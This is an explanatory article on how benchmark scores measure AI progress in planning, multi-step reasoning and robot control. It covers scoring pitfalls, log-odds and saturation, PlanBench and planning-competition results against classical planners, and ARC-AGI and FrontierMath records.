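# How fast AI planning, reasoning and robot control are improving, as measured by benchmarks

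## What is compared, and how a score becomes a growth rate

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) test planning, multi-step reasoning and embodied control separately. They test planning with competitions and puzzle sets, reasoning with mathematics problems and abstract games, and control with simulated kitchens and real robot arms. People use the published scores to argue that one ability is improving faster than another. Such comparisons depend on what the tests contain and on the arithmetic that turns a score into a growth rate.

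*Planning* means finding a sequence of actions that turns a given starting state into a goal state. For example, someone with four errands, including a trip to a bank that closes at noon, is planning when she works out the order of the stops. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson at SRI International gave the problem a standard form in 1971, when they built a program called STRIPS. A STRIPS problem lists what is true at the start, what must be true at the end, and the available actions, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. A computer can check a proposed plan against this list one action at a time.

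*Multi-step reasoning* means solving a problem whose answer depends on a chain of correct intermediate steps. To split a restaurant bill, for example, you might subtract the voucher, add the tip, divide by the number of guests, then adjust for the one who drank no wine. A mistake in any step makes the result wrong. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models reason, separates models that write out their steps from models that work inside the network and print only an answer, but a test that grades final answers scores both in the same way.

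*Embodied control* means using sensor readings to move a real or simulated robot so that it achieves a task. People do something similar when they pour tea, watching the level in the cup and tilting the pot back before it overflows, almost entirely without thinking in words.

### Clearing a table

Clearing a table after a meal takes planning, reasoning and robot control. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot system that splits such a job between two neural networks. The upper one is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. It uses the camera images and the person's request to write a short command, such as to pick up a cup. The lower one is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network trained on robot data that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. The upper network runs every second, or immediately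 if the person speaks, while the lower one issues movements much more often.

Suppose the person asks the robot to take dishes only from guests who have finished eating. The upper network has to infer from a half-full plate that the guest is still eating, which is reasoning, and decide what to lift first, which is planning. The lower network has to grip a wet rim. If the robot clears seven tables out of ten, its success rate (the share of test tasks or trials completed) is 70%. That figure doesn't show whether the three failures came from misjudging a plate, lifting dishes in the wrong order or dropping a glass.

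Tests without robots also mix abilities. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions, and commentators usually classify it as a reasoning test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, lists four components: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives statistical evidence of the same overlap. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If reasoning tests measured something distinct from knowledge tests, two reasoning tests should rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Among the 17 capability benchmarks, this was often not the case. The study left out every task that needed more than one exchange with the model, so its result applies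 to written questions and not directly to robots. For written tests, the result suggests that a benchmark's label is a weak guide to what it measures, and that one general improvement in a model can show up as progress in several "abilities" at once.

### From scores to a trend line

Desai and colleagues define a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. In robotics, the dataset is a list of tasks with starting positions for the objects, and the metric is usually the success rate. To turn benchmark scores into a trend, an analyst chooses the tasks, scores a series of models on them, keeps only the models that set a record when they came out, plots those records against release dates, and fits a curve. The slope of the curve is the growth rate, and each of these steps can skew it.

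What a one-point gain means depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a forum post that its author calls not carefully vetted, illustrates this with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The same 20-point jump on 300 problems might come from a broad gain in mathematics or from one new technique that solves 60 similar problems. The argument is clearly right even without vetting, and it applies to robot benchmarks too. If a designer adds twenty drawer-opening tasks, opening drawers counts for more of the total score.

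Task sets also contain label errors, meaning wrong entries in the answer key. These cap the score, because a model that answers a mislabelled problem correctly loses the point. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, audited FrontierMath and found errors in 42% of the problems (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed across all tiers. The models kept roughly the same order on the new version, but all scored higher. A line drawn through old-version scores from May and new-version scores from July would therefore count corrections to the answer key as AI progress.

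Contamination also raises scores. Test questions, or close copies, get into a model's training data, so the model can recall answers it should work out. The usual remedy is to keep the test set secret. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that benchmarks with private test sets lost their ability to separate the leading models about as much as public ones did, but the comparison is weak because it included only four private benchmarks and 56 public ones. Models with web access can also find answers during the test, so evaluators have to keep an up-to-date list of banned sites, as Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes.

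The harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act during a test, is the largest source of distortion at the scoring step. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, Epoch AI reports that changing the harness alone changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The gap was far wider on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. A trend that mixed scores from the two would reflect differences between harnesses as much as differences between models. The equivalent choice in robotics is the control interface, the level at which a model commands a robot, which ranges from setting motor torques to giving instructions to a trained controller.

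Smaller differences in settings also affect scores. A developer reported 65% for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, while Epoch AI got a mean of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to evaluation settings. Some of the spread is due to chance. On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 77% will typically score about three points above or below that on a single run.

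Chance distorts the trend most at the third step, when the analyst keeps only the record scores. If five equally good models take a test of that size, and chance affects each score independently, the highest score will on average be about 3.5 points above the models' expected score. Only that highest score enters the trend. The excess grows as people test more models.

A model's release date is fixed, but its best-known score can keep changing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, with no change to the model, once the harness retained its reasoning and condensed old history. On a chart of scores by release date, the model would move up 25 percentage points at the same date. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, although ARC Prize's later runs with Astra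 show an effect in the same direction.

The last step, fitting a curve to the scores, also involves a choice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) merged many benchmarks into one capability score and fitted a straight line to the record-setting models, with a slope of 0.55 units a year. A second fit, which allowed the line one bend, placed the bend in April 2024, with a slope of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. The two fits lead to different forecasts, even though they use the same scores.

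### Points, failures and log-odds

Even with a clean series of scores, there are several ways to measure a system's improvement. *Percentage points* measure the difference between two success rates. The *failure rate* is the share of tasks a system gets wrong, and its improvement is a ratio, so a drop from 10% to 5% is a twofold cut. *Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures, or ln(p / (1 − p)) for a success rate p. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of zero, 90% has 2.2, and 10% has −2.2.

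| Rise in success rate | Percentage points | Failure rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | +9 | 99% to 90%, divided by 1.1 | +2.4 |
| 50% to 90% | +40 | 50% to 10%, divided by 5 | +2.2 |
| 90% to 99% | +9 | 10% to 1%, divided by 10 | +2.4 |

Suppose a planning system's success rate rises from 50% to 90% in one year, and a robot's rises from 90% to 99% in the same year. Three correct ways of comparing them give different results. The planning system gained more than four times as many percentage points. The robot cut its failure rate by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of five for the planning system. Measured in log-odds, the robot improved slightly more.

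Which measure matters depends on the use. Percentage points are the natural unit for someone who wants to know how many more tasks a machine can take over. The failure rate matters more to a restaurant with a hundred tables a night, where the robot's nine-point gain cuts accidents from ten to one. The first row of the table shows a case where failure rates are a poor guide: a system that goes from 1% to 10% succeeds ten times as often, but its failure rate falls only from 99% to 90%.

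Which of two improvements is larger in percentage points can depend on whether a test scores single steps or whole jobs. Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the steps fail independently. Raising the success rate per step from 50% to 90% raises the success rate for the whole job from 0.1% to 35%. Raising the rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the rate for the whole job from 35% to 90%, which is a larger gain. Planning, reasoning and control all involve long chains of steps, so the length of the tasks in a benchmark affects how fast its scores appear to climb.

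A *doubling time* is the time a quantity takes to double if it grows exponentially. For a quantity that rises from a to b over a period t, it equals t × ln 2 / ln(b / a). A success rate of 60% cannot double, so doubling times need a measure without a ceiling. One such measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes with a stated probability. Another is the odds of success, which are 1:1 at a 50% success rate, 9:1 at 90% and 99:1 at 99%. A constant doubling time of the odds is equivalent to a steady yearly gain in log-odds. The planning system's odds doubled every 3.8 months and the robot's every 3.5 months.

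### Why scores trace an S

A success rate cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and this alone bends its path. When a model is weak, nearly every task is out of reach and a real improvement changes little. Later it comes level with the bulk of the tasks and the score shoots up. In the end only a few hard items remain, and the score crawls. Ho and colleagues write this as

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α is a slope, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped logistic function. The slope is steep if the tasks are all about equally hard and shallow if their difficulty is widely spread.

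If ability grows by one unit every year, with α set to 1, and starts four units below the benchmark's difficulty, the yearly scores are 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. An observer in the fourth year would report that progress was accelerating, and one in the eighth would report that it was running out, although ability grew at the same rate throughout. Real task sets give less regular curves because their difficulties come in clumps, but the curves still flatten at both ends. Guessing raises the bottom of the curve (to 25% on a test with four options), and label errors lower the top.

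In this model the log-odds of the score equal α(C − D), so they rise in a straight line when ability grows steadily. This is the reason to use log-odds in a comparison. They remove the compression of scores near 0% and 100%, but they do not put different benchmarks on a common unit, because the gain in log-odds is α times the gain in ability, and the slope α depends on the benchmark. If a planning test has twice the slope of a robot test, the same gain in ability produces twice the gain in log-odds on the planning test. Log-odds are also sensitive to single trials near the ends of the scale. In a series of 100 trials, one more success raises the log-odds by 0.04 at the middle of the scale and by 0.7 between 98 and 99 successes, and a perfect run has no finite log-odds.

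### What saturation does to a trend

A benchmark is *saturated* when its best scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. Akhtar and colleagues require both that the leading models be statistically indistinguishable and that they be close to the ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. They measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks by dividing the gap between the first and fifth scores by the expected noise. On 29 of the 60, the leaders were close enough together for a rating of high or very high saturation. However, the index uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so a test on which five models are all stuck at 30% can get the same rating, and some of the 29 may only have stagnated. Small test sets were rated more saturated than large ones because their noise hides the remaining differences,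 which is a bad sign for robot tests with few trials.

Benchmarks become less precise well before scores reach 100%. *A benchmark is a sensor*, another forum post, estimates how precisely a score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath measures a model's general ability. A score of 50% determines that ability to within 0.75 points on an index that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4. The estimate is less precise at 95% because the S-curve is flatter there. Its steepness at a score s is proportional to s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, about a fifth as much. The post assumes equal noise at every score but notes that real scores scatter less near the ends, so the loss of precision is probably less than fivefold.

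If an analyst keeps a saturated benchmark in the series, the result is a flat line that looks like a slowdown. If the benchmark's label errors cap the score at 97%, the log-odds stop at 3.5 however good the models become. If the analyst replaces the benchmark, the new one is usually harder, so scores fall back towards the minimum and the series restarts in different units. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by researchers.

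The same problem affects comparisons between abilities, because their benchmarks are rarely at the same point on the curve. If a planning score starts at 88% and a robot score at 27%, and both underlying abilities grow at the steady pace of the earlier example, the planning score rises by 7 points over the next year and the robot score by 23.

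## Planning: PlanBench and the planning competition tasks

Planning has the cleanest scoring of the three abilities, because a program can check every answer. Researchers write the tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which descends from STRIPS and dates from the first International Planning Competition in 1998. PDDL splits a STRIPS-style description into two files. The domain file lists the actions and the *predicates*, which are the kinds of fact that can be true or false. The task file lists the objects, the start state and the goal.

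The best-known domain is Blocksworld, where a single robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. It has four actions: pick-up and put-down move a block from and to the table, while unstack and stack move it from and to the top of another block. In PDDL, the stack action looks like this:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
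               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

To stack block x on block y, the hand must be holding x, and y must be clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. Afterwards x is on y, the hand is empty, and y is no longer clear.

Suppose block C sits on A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is to have A on B. The shortest plan has four actions: unstack C from A, put C down, pick A up, and stack A on B. Researchers usually check plans with a program called VAL, which carries out the actions in order. If a plan starts by picking up A, VAL rejects it because C is on top of A. There is no partial credit, so a 500-action plan with one invalid action scores zero.

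These problems are hard because there are so many possible arrangements. With the hand empty, three blocks can stand in 13 ways, five blocks in 501 and ten blocks in about 59 million. Classical planners, programs written specifically for such problems, search the most promising states first. One common guide estimates how far a state is from the goal by assuming that actions never undo anything. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.93 between an estimate of this kind and the length of the shortest plan on tasks from three domains. The estimate needs no training, so language models are compared with a strong baseline.

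### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University released PlanBench in 2022 to test language models on such tasks. Its most-used part is a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld tasks that are very small by the standards of classical planning, each with three to five blocks and solvable in 2 to 16 actions.

The group also made copies of the 600 tasks with the names changed, which is called *obfuscation*. Mystery Blocksworld replaces "stack", "clear" and the other terms with unrelated words, and a later version uses random strings such as "xk7f". Renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, because the states, rules and valid plans stay the same. But a language model can no longer use the meanings of the English words, or easily draw on the thousands of Blocksworld solutions in its training data. If a model solves the original and fails the renamed copy,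 it was probably relying on the words or on memory rather than on the rules in the files.

Debnath and colleagues renamed more and more of the predicates in small Blocksworld tasks, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The models never declined to answer, but they produced more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions weren't met. Because only the names changed, the experiment isolates their effect well. The models were older open-weight ones, though, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current models.

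*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports results up to autumn 2024. On ordinary Blocksworld, the best language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the tasks. On Mystery Blocksworld, no model reached 5%, and most solved none unless the prompt included a worked example.

Then OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to write out a long hidden chain of reasoning before it answers. Within a week of its release, it had solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks, nearly saturating that set. It solved 52.8% of Mystery Blocksworld and 37.3% of the version with random strings, so the renamed sets still left much room for improvement.

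The 97.8% score depended on the tasks being small. On 110 ordinary Blocksworld tasks with 6 to 20 blocks, each needing at least 20 actions, o1-preview solved 23.6%. Valmeekam and colleagues also altered 100 of the small tasks so that no plan could reach the goal. The model correctly called 27% of them unsolvable but produced a complete plan for 54%.

### The argument that language models can't plan

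Kambhampati's group drew a general conclusion from the early results, summed up in the slogan "LLMs can't plan". The group argues that a language model, which learns to continue text, responds to a planning problem by assembling something that resembles the plans in its training data. They call this approximate retrieval. Planning requires keeping track of what each action changes and abandoning sequences of actions that can't reach the goal. Retrieval can produce a convincing plan for a familiar problem, but it should break down when the names change or the problem grows, and it did in both cases.

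Another test strengthens the argument. Even with a dictionary for translating Mystery Blocksworld into ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved only 10% of the tasks, compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones. Language models translate well between notations, so the dictionary should close most of the gap if a model can reason about blocks.

Another part of the argument is about guarantees, and it holds however a model works inside. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all 600 tasks in every version at an average of 0.265 seconds each on a personal computer, and any plan it returns is correct. o1-preview took 40 seconds on an ordinary task and 111 seconds on one with random strings, and it cost $42 per hundred tasks. Its output didn't show which answers were wrong. The group proposes letting a language model suggest plans and having a separate program check them. In earlier tests,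 that arrangement reached 82% on part of the Blocksworld set.

After o1-preview, the group kept the slogan for ordinary language models and put o1 in a new category, the large reasoning model, which it described as an approximate reasoner. The distinction corresponds to a difference in training, and in every later set of results the large jump comes between models without reasoning training and models with it, though a critic could complain that the new category protects the thesis by redefining its subject. The retrieval argument's predictions about larger and renamed problems were reasonable for the models of 2023. They have since failed for the best models, as the competition tasks show, but the point about guarantees still holds.

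### The competition tasks

The main evidence on recent models comes from *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the tasks themselves in training. The tasks are far larger than PlanBench's. Blocksworld tasks have 5 to 477 blocks, and one elevator task has 470 passengers.

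Each model received the domain file, the task file, a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains. It had one attempt per task and no tools. The ban on tools matters because a model with a command line could write a search program or run Fast Downward. VAL checked every plan. The first version of the study, from November 2025, compared three reasoning models with LAMA, a well-established classical planner. An expanded version added older and newer models and compared them with three classical planners, which each had 30 minutes per task.

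GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of the planners solved 234. When all names were replaced by random strings, GPT-5's total fell to 152, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only to 231, three fewer than the best planner's. This is a very large change from two years earlier, when nearly every model failed at Mystery Blocksworld with five blocks.

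The lead over the planners is only 11 tasks, or three percentage points, based on a single attempt at each task. A second run could plausibly narrow or reverse it.

The totals also average over very uneven results. The domain scores from the first version of the study make this plain:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
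| Blocksworld: rearrange blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches, minding allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
| Floortile: robots paint a pattern on a floor | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic: an elevator delivers passengers | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| Rovers: planetary rovers collect samples and send data | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto marked cells | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
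| Spanner: gather spanners, then tighten nuts at a gate | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| Transport: vehicles deliver packages | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |
| All 360 | 204 | 205 | 152 | 155 | 146 |

GPT-5 and LAMA solve about the same number of tasks overall, but each does better in different domains. GPT-5 solves 50 more tasks than LAMA across Spanner and Childsnack, and 49 fewer across Blocksworld, Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban and Transport. Without Spanner, LAMA leads by 189 tasks to 160.

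Differences between the domains explain part of this pattern. In Spanner the agent walks one way along a corridor towards the gate, and each spanner works once. Picking up every spanner along the way solves every task of this kind, however large. This rule is obvious to a person, but a planner that estimates distances by ignoring what actions undo doesn't account for spanners being used up or for the agent being unable to turn back, so it wastes its search. Sokoban has no such rule. Boxes can be pushed but not pulled, and a wrong push may ruin the task many moves later, so the solver has to explore. Language models seem to do well where a general method exists and poorly where they must search. Rovers fits this explanation less well, because it has a workable method too, yet GPT-5 solved only 14 tasks there against LAMA's 34. LAMA's plans for Rovers run to as many as 1,194 actions, so length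 may be the obstacle.

Even so, Corrêa and colleagues found that the models produced several valid plans with more than 500 actions. If each action has the same, independent chance of failing, a model that gets half of its 500-action plans right makes a mistake about once every 720 actions.

GPT-5 solved fewer than half of the study's Blocksworld tasks. The largest task in the set had 477 blocks, and the longest plan that LAMA found had 1,194 steps. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, overstate these findings by citing the study as showing that language models solved tasks up to that size, with plans up to that length.

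### How steep is the climb?

The series 0, 20, 205 and 245 rises steeply, but it is a weak measure of the rate of progress.

The expanded study covers seven models from three companies. The largest gain is between two OpenAI models released less than four months apart, with the success rate rising from 6% for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 to 57% for GPT-5 in August. That is a rate of more than 160 percentage points a year, which can't continue. GPT-5 also has reasoning training, which GPT-4.1 lacks, so the gain doesn't only reflect the passage of time. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model first released in January 2025, three months before GPT-4.1, solved 157 tasks, more than GPT-4.1 did. A chart of all the models by date would therefore show performance falling before it rose.

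A fairer estimate compares models of the same kind from the same developer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, first released in March 2025, solved 155 tasks (43%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released by February 2026, solved 245 (68%). The failure rate fell by a factor of 1.8 in about eleven months. On the obfuscated tasks, the share solved rose by almost as much, from 41% to 64%. This is fast progress, but it is roughly a sixth of the pace that the two OpenAI models suggest, and the estimate still rests on two data points.

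A model's score depends on how much it reasons during a given run as well as on its training, and recent *Mystery Blocksworld* results hint that the effect can be large. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists 60.5% for Claude 4.6 and 6.2% for GPT-5.2, apparently for direct planning on the 600 Mystery tasks. o1-preview, which is more than a year older than GPT-5.2, solved 52.8% of them. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become that much worse at planning, and a run with little or no reasoning would explain GPT-5.2's low score.

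Obfuscation only partly shows whether models reason from the rules. Corrêa and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised a domain despite its random names. For example, a domain with four actions, one object held at a time and a relation that forms towers is almost certainly Blocksworld. A model that recognises the domain can translate the task back and apply what it remembers. Recognising it takes some reasoning, and GPT-4 couldn't make use of the translation even when it was in the prompt. But a high score on renamed tasks doesn't prove that a model would do as well in a domain nobody has written about.

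In four of the eight domains in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro unexpectedly solved more tasks when the names were obfuscated, including 28 Blocksworld tasks against 21 with normal names. Random variation between single attempts could explain some of this. Extra reasoning could also have helped, since the model used many more reasoning tokens (the units of text in its hidden working) on the obfuscated tasks. If unfamiliar names lead a model to reason for longer, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the names themselves.

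The comparison favors LAMA on computing resources. LAMA ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of graphics memory, and the tests of GPT-5 cost about $100. Nobody has shown what a classical planner could do with the same resources. A classical planner is still the sensible choice for someone who needs plans for a warehouse now and has a PDDL description of it. A language model has the advantage when nobody has written such a description, but these tasks don't test that case.

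### Short plans, clocks and quantities

Any valid plan solves a competition task. It doesn't have to be the shortest (optimal planning), and the tasks have no actions that take time and overlap (temporal planning) or quantities, such as fuel, to keep within limits (numeric planning). Most industrial problems involve at least one of these three kinds of planning.

Bohnet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, looked at plan length with Gemini 3 Pro. They built Blocksworld tasks in which no two of the goal blocks, the ones that must end up in the new tower, start in the same tower. The shortest plan then has a length that anyone can calculate:

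length = 2 × (number of blocks lying on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1).

Each obstructing block takes two actions to move to the table, and each goal block after the first takes two actions to pick up and stack. If seven blocks lie on one goal block and three on another, the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions. Gemini found shortest plans for some tasks with over 100 goal blocks, while LAMA and a planner that guarantees shortest plans stopped succeeding at about 25 goal blocks.

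The planners had only 60 seconds per task, though, compared with 30 minutes in the competition-task study, and the company was testing its own model. The tasks are also unusually well suited to a model that writes its plan step by step, because each tower can be cleared independently. The model used a steady 47 or so reasoning tokens for each action of the shortest plan, as one would expect if it worked through the towers in turn. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, so that the order of clearing mattered, the success rate stayed at about 58%, but the share of tasks solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which describes the model as tracking the optimal length with near-perfect precision, since only about a third of its valid plans were as short as possible even in the easier setting.

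### Why the AI Index lists planning as a weakness

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published its yearly survey of AI in April 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro was already available. The institute's summary, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), lists "managing multiple-step planning" and telling the time among the things at which AI lags behind, but it doesn't name a benchmark.

The likely basis is the planning section of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which has only one set of results. The section is titled PlanBench, but its numbers are not PlanBench scores. Its charts cite Corrêa and colleagues, and their values for LAMA, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight domains of 45 tasks each exactly match those in the first version of the competition-task study. The apparent dispute between the Stanford survey and the competition-task study is therefore very probably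 about how to read a single table.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* makes planning look like a weakness of language models partly because its charts stop at the models of 2025. They leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first model in the series to pass the best planner. The bigger reason is that the report shows results domain by domain, without totals. LAMA leads GPT-5 in five domains, ties in one and trails in two, but their totals are a draw.

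The survey also misleadingly describes obfuscation as scrambling the task descriptions "to disguise their structure". Obfuscation replaces the familiar words but leaves the structure unchanged, so the models still had every rule they needed. A reader who takes the phrase literally will think the models failed because the problem itself was jumbled.

The survey's judgement that planning "lags behind" is true if the comparison is with AI's scores in other subjects. Models that win medals in mathematics were still failing about 43% of these tasks in 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fails about a third. Compared with specialised planning software such as LAMA, which fails at a similar rate, the judgement was already doubtful for GPT-5 and is out of date for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study has no human baseline.

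### Newer models and other kinds of planning

The competition-task series ends with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is several generations behind the current leaders. The planning scores for later models come from a different kind of test, *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of picture puzzles about connection, enclosure and knots. In its five planning games, the model receives an image, makes a move, receives the result and continues until it succeeds or runs out of moves. It might rotate pieces of pipe until they all connect, or place blocks to trap a moving cat.

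Planning success rose quickly across three successive OpenAI models, from 8.0% of episodes for GPT-5.5 to 19.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 49.8% for GPT-6 Astra. On the benchmark's reasoning questions, which are about similar pictures but require no action, the same models scored 18.6%, 24.3% and 59.5%. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, planning gained 30 points and reasoning 35, so whatever improved was probably common to both. Planning grew by a larger factor, but it started from a lower score, where a small gain can produce a large factor.

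Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more planning competition tasks than the best classical planner, but it succeeded in only 4.2% of the MindTopo planning episodes, where random moves succeed in 0.5%. The competition tasks provide a complete written list of facts and rules, while MindTopo provides a picture. Difficulty reading the picture probably explains much of the gap, and a robot faces the same difficulty before it can plan anything.

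Planning from a written description may itself consist of more than one skill. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave eleven open-weight models 1,040 questions on eight parts of planning, such as whether an action is possible now, what a state looks like after it, and which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan. They then asked how many separate abilities it takes to explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two abilities gave the best balance of fit and simplicity, combined in the form

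P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the demands that a question makes on each, and σ is the S-shaped function from the previous section. Because the two terms multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the second term is 0.3, the model will be right at most 30% of the time, however good it becomes at the first.

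Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability, following the immediate consequences of actions, but hardly improved the second, working out what can be reached at all and what every plan must pass through. LAMA also uses these unavoidable waypoints to guide its search. The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that the small models' limitation can be overcome. But if larger models have the same split between the two abilities, higher scores on a planning benchmark could come mostly from the first. Progress would then slow on tasks like Sokoban, where following each move correctly is not enough to find a solution.

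## Multi-step reasoning: ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

A planning competition task lists all its rules in advance. The ARC-AGI puzzles, probably the best-known tests of multi-step reasoning, leave the rule out, and the solver has to infer it from examples. François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and its output, and asks for the output that belongs to a new input. A very small puzzle might look like this, with # and o standing for two colours:

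```
Example 1             Example 2             Test

# # #     # # #       # # #     # # #       # # # . # # #
# . #  →  # o #       # . .  →  # . .       # . # . # . .  →  ?
# # #     # # #       # # #     # # #       # # # . # # #
```

The first example suggests that the rule is to fill the middle of a shape. The second shows that a shape with a gap stays empty. So in the test grid, the solver should fill the left shape and leave the right one empty. Real grids have up to 30 rows and columns and ten colours. The solver gets two attempts, and every cell has to be right.

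ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, combines several rules in one puzzle. In the example above, the fill colour might also depend on how many gaps the neighbouring shape has.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with turn-based games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, the player receives no instructions or objective. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Before planning a route, the player has to find out what each action does, which shapes are dangerous and what ends the level. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's competition, describes this as a change from static to interactive reasoning and lists memory among the abilities the games require.

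An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions an AI needs to finish each level, so it isn't the share of games won. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. An AI that needs more actions than that gets less credit, and later levels count for more than the easy opening ones. A typical person would not get full marks, even though people can solve all the games, as ARC Prize often points out. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

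FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark with four tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research-level. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens per problem. It then submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. A computer can check this answer, and the argument that led to it isn't graded.

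### The records

| Test | Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | unpublished puzzles |
| | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 per puzzle |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | unpublished puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | standard harness, first prompt, rescored in April |
| | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | standard harness |
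| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | standard harness |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | standard harness, "high" effort only |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | standard harness, "max" effort |
| Tier 4 | July 2025 | best at launch | about 5% | original 50 problems |
| | late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original problems |
| | early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original problems |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected set of 43 |

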